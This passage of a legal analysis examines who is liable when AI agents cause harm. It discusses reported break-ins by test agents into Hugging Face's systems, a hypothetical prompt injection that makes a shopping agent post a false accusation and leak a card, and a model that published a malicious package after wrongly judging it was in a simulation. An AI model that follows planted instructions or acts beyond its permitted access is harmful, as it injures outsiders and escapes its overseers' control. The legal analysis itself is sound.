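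*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) identifies a CFAA provision on reckless damage as a possible basis for prosecution. A prosecutor could call OpenAI reckless for reducing the models' safeguards, testing their ability to hack and leaving one indirect link to the internet. But the provision applies only to someone who first "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so recklessness about the access itself would not be enough.

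The cited precedents are limited in the same way, because the defendants in both cases chose to send software to other people's computers, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose to send anything to Hugging Face. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers. In 2021, another court let a customer sue Porsche over a remote update that had allegedly damaged a car. Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to prove the same violation.

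The companies' position may weaken with each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company could say it didn't know its models might do this. Even OpenAI had some warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and that staff decided not to stop the test. However, knowing that agents are misbehaving in a test doesn't mean knowing that they will enter another company's systems.

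Prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Mills also reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". In a first civil case, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, as Kovacs (2026) reported on 30 September in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Civil law is more promising for victims than criminal law because carelessness is often enough to establish liability.

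### A false accusation and a leaked card

Suppose the shoe agent reads a review in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and follows them. It uses the user's account to post on a public forum that Lena Ortiz, who runs a small shoe repair business, sells counterfeits. It then sends the name, address and card number of the user's sister, whose card the user had saved, to the attacker's website. Ortiz loses customers. The sister's bank refunds the fraudulent charges, but strangers now have her home address, and nobody can find the attacker.

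### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, Ortiz or the sister would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. According to the California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 bill, the state's general rule is that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

The user asked only for shoes and never saw the post. In the US, a private person suing for defamation must show at least negligence, so Ortiz would need evidence that the user was careless, for example by switching off approvals for public posts. The sister could point out that the user let an agent use an account containing her card. Her claim would be much weaker if she had agreed to that.

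The provider had more ways to prevent both injuries. It could have asked for approval before the agent posted in public, or blocked card numbers from going to an unfamiliar site. Whether it had to do so depends partly on cost. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of that harm.

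Consider a service with 10 million users and about 1,000 successful attacks a year, as in the earlier calculation. If 100 of these attacks each cost an outsider $5,000, the expected harm is $500,000 a year. Suppose each agent posts or sends something once a month. Asking users to approve every post or message would take 120 million approvals a year. At five seconds each and $20 an hour, that is about $3.3 million of users' time, so leaving out this precaution wouldn't be negligent under Hand's test. Asking only when the recipient or the content came from a web page, perhaps one time in 20, would take about $167,000 of users' time, so a provider that left this out would fail the test. But if users caught only a third of the attacks, the benefit would also be about $167,000, and the test wouldn't clearly favor either side. These figures are invented, but a court would face the same kind of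 calculation, and providers hold most of the data for it.

The sister would also have to show a harm that the law compensates. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, and her bank has already refunded the charges. Her worry about who has her address may not be enough.

Ortiz has a stronger claim because defamation law exists to protect reputations. But in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, and the court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings that it makes mistakes. Readers of the forum would see the accusation under a customer's name, with no such warning.

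Neither woman can expect much compensation from the websites. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects the forum that displays the accusation and the shop that displayed the hostile review, because other people supplied the text. Courts haven't settled whether Section 230 also protects a provider whose model composed the post. In the EU, a site can lose its protection if it learns of illegal content and leaves it up.

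### When the provider has published the danger

A defendant in a negligence case is usually liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm. OpenAI has said publicly that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so it would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. Ortiz would only have to show that OpenAI could predict harm of this general kind, not this particular review.

The provider could still argue that the attacker's crime, not its own carelessness, caused the injury. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but much less readily when the missing precaution was meant to prevent that very crime, as when a hotel ignores a broken lock and a burglar gets in.

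Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that prompt injection is so well documented that developers without adequate safeguards may owe their users a duty of care. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, over which the clothing company Guess settled with the Federal Trade Commission in 2003 for failing to protect its customers. Extending the duty to outsiders requires a further argument, since Ortiz was never anyone's customer. But the danger to her is just as predictable, and she could not read the provider's warnings or choose a safer agent.

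Using published warnings as evidence could discourage companies from publishing them, but the effect is probably limited for indirect prompt injection. Researchers have described the attack publicly since 2023, so a provider that published no warning still couldn't plausibly claim ignorance. A warning mainly makes it easier to prove what a particular company knew.

The provider's better defence is that it took reasonable care and the attack succeeded anyway. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision about safeguards before they make it, including the risks they considered and who approved it. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. A low published attack rate, such as 2.87%, would help the provider but may not reassure a juror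 who has just heard Ortiz's story.

### Why the software is not an agent in law

An employer pays for injuries that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the same rule applied to web agents, a person harmed by one wouldn't have to prove that the user or provider had been careless.

The rule doesn't fit software, because agency in American law is a relationship between two persons, in which one agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A program can't agree to anything, owe loyalty or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Someone who injures a passer-by with a tool is generally liable only if they were careless with it, so Ortiz's case again depends on negligence.

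A court could apply by analogy the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, but it would have to decide whether the user or the provider is the employer. The user set the task and would have received the shoes, while the provider trained the model, wrote its standing instructions and can quickly change its behaviour. The rule may also not apply, because it covers only conduct within the scope of the job and accusing a shoe repairer has little to do with buying shoes.

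A company that provides an AI agent is a legal person, unlike its software, so it can be someone's agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, whose software screened applications, had acted as the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law. This argument helps a claimant sue the company behind the software, but it doesn't make every user liable for that company's mistakes.

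### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer whom Tucker quotes, compared an AI developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. But the law generally makes the owner of an escaped tiger pay for the injuries even if the cage was locked.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants American courts to treat advanced AI similarly, under the existing rule for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. He argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. A widely used version of the rule covers only activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that are not in common use.

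Prompt injection fits one part of this test, since the risk remains even with good safeguards, but it fits the other parts badly. Ortiz and the sister suffered no physical harm, and an activity with more than 10 million users is arguably in common use. Testing a model's hacking skills with reduced safeguards is a stronger candidate because very few companies do it, but a court would still have to extend the rule beyond physical harm to cover harm to computers and data.

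Legislators could go further than courts. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. For example, a developer that has to pay for a shopping company's mistakes might decide to run the shopping service itself so that it can control the safeguards.

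### Software as a product in the EU

Product liability is a form of strict liability limited to defective products. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died by suicide to proceed with claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app. The same year, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

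The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's laptop or in the provider's cloud, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses. The injured person needn't have bought or used the product to claim compensation.

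The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification is a software update. A provider that gives an existing agent a new model in January 2027 could therefore bring the agent under the new rules if the change creates risks not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

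A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Several provisions seem almost written for prompt injection:

- A weakness in cybersecurity can be a defect, and a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.
- If an attacker exploits the defect, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same.
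- The manufacturer can't exclude or cap its liability by contract.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect. A court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and it must presume a defect if the provider doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The provider can try to rebut either presumption.

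Under the directive, manufacturers have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. A provider that has published research on prompt injection can hardly use that defence. The provider could instead argue that its agent wasn't defective, because the public can't expect an agent to resist every attack. The directive doesn't specify how many failures make an agent defective.

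These advantages hardly help Ortiz or the sister, because the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It expressly excludes data leaks, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses, and it doesn't list injury to reputation. If the agent had deleted the sister's family photographs instead of leaking her address, she could claim the cost of recovering them, provided she had no backup. Ortiz would have a claim only if the accusation had caused medically recognised psychological harm. Hugging Face couldn't claim at all, since only natural persons can.

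The sister has a better claim in the EU under the GDPR, which covers distress as well as financial loss. In a 2023 case about data stolen from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can count as damage. It also held that an organisation must prove its security was appropriate, and isn't excused merely because criminals broke in. The user would probably be exempt, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities. The provider would be liable if it was responsible for the processing, but it may argue that it only acted for the user.

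### The withdrawn directive and California's AB 316

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those brought by companies. If a claimant proved that a provider had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that this caused the AI system's harmful output. For most web agents, which the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult to prove. Ortiz would still have had to prove fault.

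The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in an October debate. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act sets duties and fines but gives injured third parties no right to compensation.

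In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer to a customer. California has barred this argument by statute since 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by AB 316, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

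The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else. The provider in Ortiz's case could argue that the attacker caused the post, though not that the model acted on its own. The statute creates no new claim, so the victim still has to prove negligence or some other wrong.

| Rule | Who can use it | Main gaps | Ortiz | The sister |
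|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU product directive | Any injured natural person | Reputation, privacy, purely financial loss, companies | Only for medically recognised harm | No |
| GDPR | People whose data someone mishandled | Harm unrelated to personal data, private users as defendants | Possibly, because the post names her | Yes, if the provider was responsible for the data |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | People and companies with a claim based on fault | Harm without fault | Would have helped to prove causation | The same |
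| California's AB 316 | Anyone with a civil claim over harm by AI | Any harm that other law doesn't compensate | Removes one defence | Removes one defence |

### Proposals for filling the gap

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) start from the problem that the July break-ins exposed, which is that a company could escape liability by replacing employees with AI if the law requires intent and software has none. They would judge AI systems by objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. A reasonable person sent to buy shoes wouldn't accuse a stranger of fraud because of a review, so by that standard the agent's conduct was wrong regardless of anyone's intent.

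It is hard to choose a standard of care for agents. Comparing an agent with a careful person could make the provider pay for almost every successful attack, because an agent can be misled by hidden instructions that a person would not see. Comparing it with other agents would reduce the provider's liability, but would leave the injured third party without compensation if all of them were equally easy to mislead.

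*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, even when a user orders them. Under the proposal, AI agents would have legal duties but not rights. This would help most when a user wants to break the law. It would help less when the agent has the facts wrong, because an agent that believes a false accusation won't recognize it as defamatory. During Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and published it. The proposal also needs a liability rule, because an agent's compliance with the law doesn't compensate people who are harmed.

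Compulsory insurance would ensure that somebody can pay. In 2020, the European Parliament recommended it for operators of high-risk AI, together with strict liability of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. Insurers could also charge less for agents with better safeguards. But they have little loss data for setting prices, and attacks on agents that share a model can cause many claims at once, whereas car accidents are mostly unrelated. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI, which suggests that some insurers would rather not cover the risk.

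Another approach, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970, places the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The provider would probably bear the loss from the leaked card, because it can block card numbers from going to new sites for all its users at once. The shop would bear the loss from a hostile review it had known about for a week. The answer may change as tools improve, and a court would have to compare the costs of several companies, each claiming that another could have acted more cheaply.

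OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. It doesn't specify who pays when an agent harms a third party. A court could use these duties to decide who had been careless, but they wouldn't settle who is liable if everyone had met them and the agent still leaked someone's data. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman has separately raised the idea of liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That idea would not cover a web agent that posts a false accusation.

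### Dividing the loss when nobody can find the attacker

The attacker deserves to pay for everything but often can't be identified, or lives where a judgment can't be enforced. The attacker's share then falls on the victim or the other defendants, depending on the law. Suppose a California jury values the injury to Ortiz's reputation at $20,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to the attacker, 25% to the provider and 5% to the user. California makes each defendant pay only its own percentage of non-economic damages, which include injury to reputation. Ortiz would collect $5,000 from the provider and $1,000 from the user, and would not recover the remaining $14,000. Her lost sales are economic damages, which California would let her recover in full from either the provider or the user.

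The EU's product directive instead makes the manufacturer pay the whole amount, even though the attacker helped cause the harm. Ortiz would need both the EU's rule on dividing liability and California's list of harms.

There is a good case for letting outsiders recover the full loss from the provider first. The provider can change the software for every user, spread the cost over its subscriptions and check the records of what happened. A limit on liability in its terms shouldn't affect Ortiz, since she never agreed to them. The provider could then recover a share from a user who had switched off a safeguard or saved someone else's card without permission, and from a site that had ignored a report of the hostile text. In the US, Section 230 would often block the claim against the site.

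Providers would pass some of this cost on to careful users, and might stop their agents from posting or sending anything without approval. That restriction would be reasonable for actions that can injure strangers. The arrangement would fail where no company provides the agent. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business, so a user who runs such an agent at home may be the only person Ortiz can sue, and may have no insurance and be unable to pay the $20,000.
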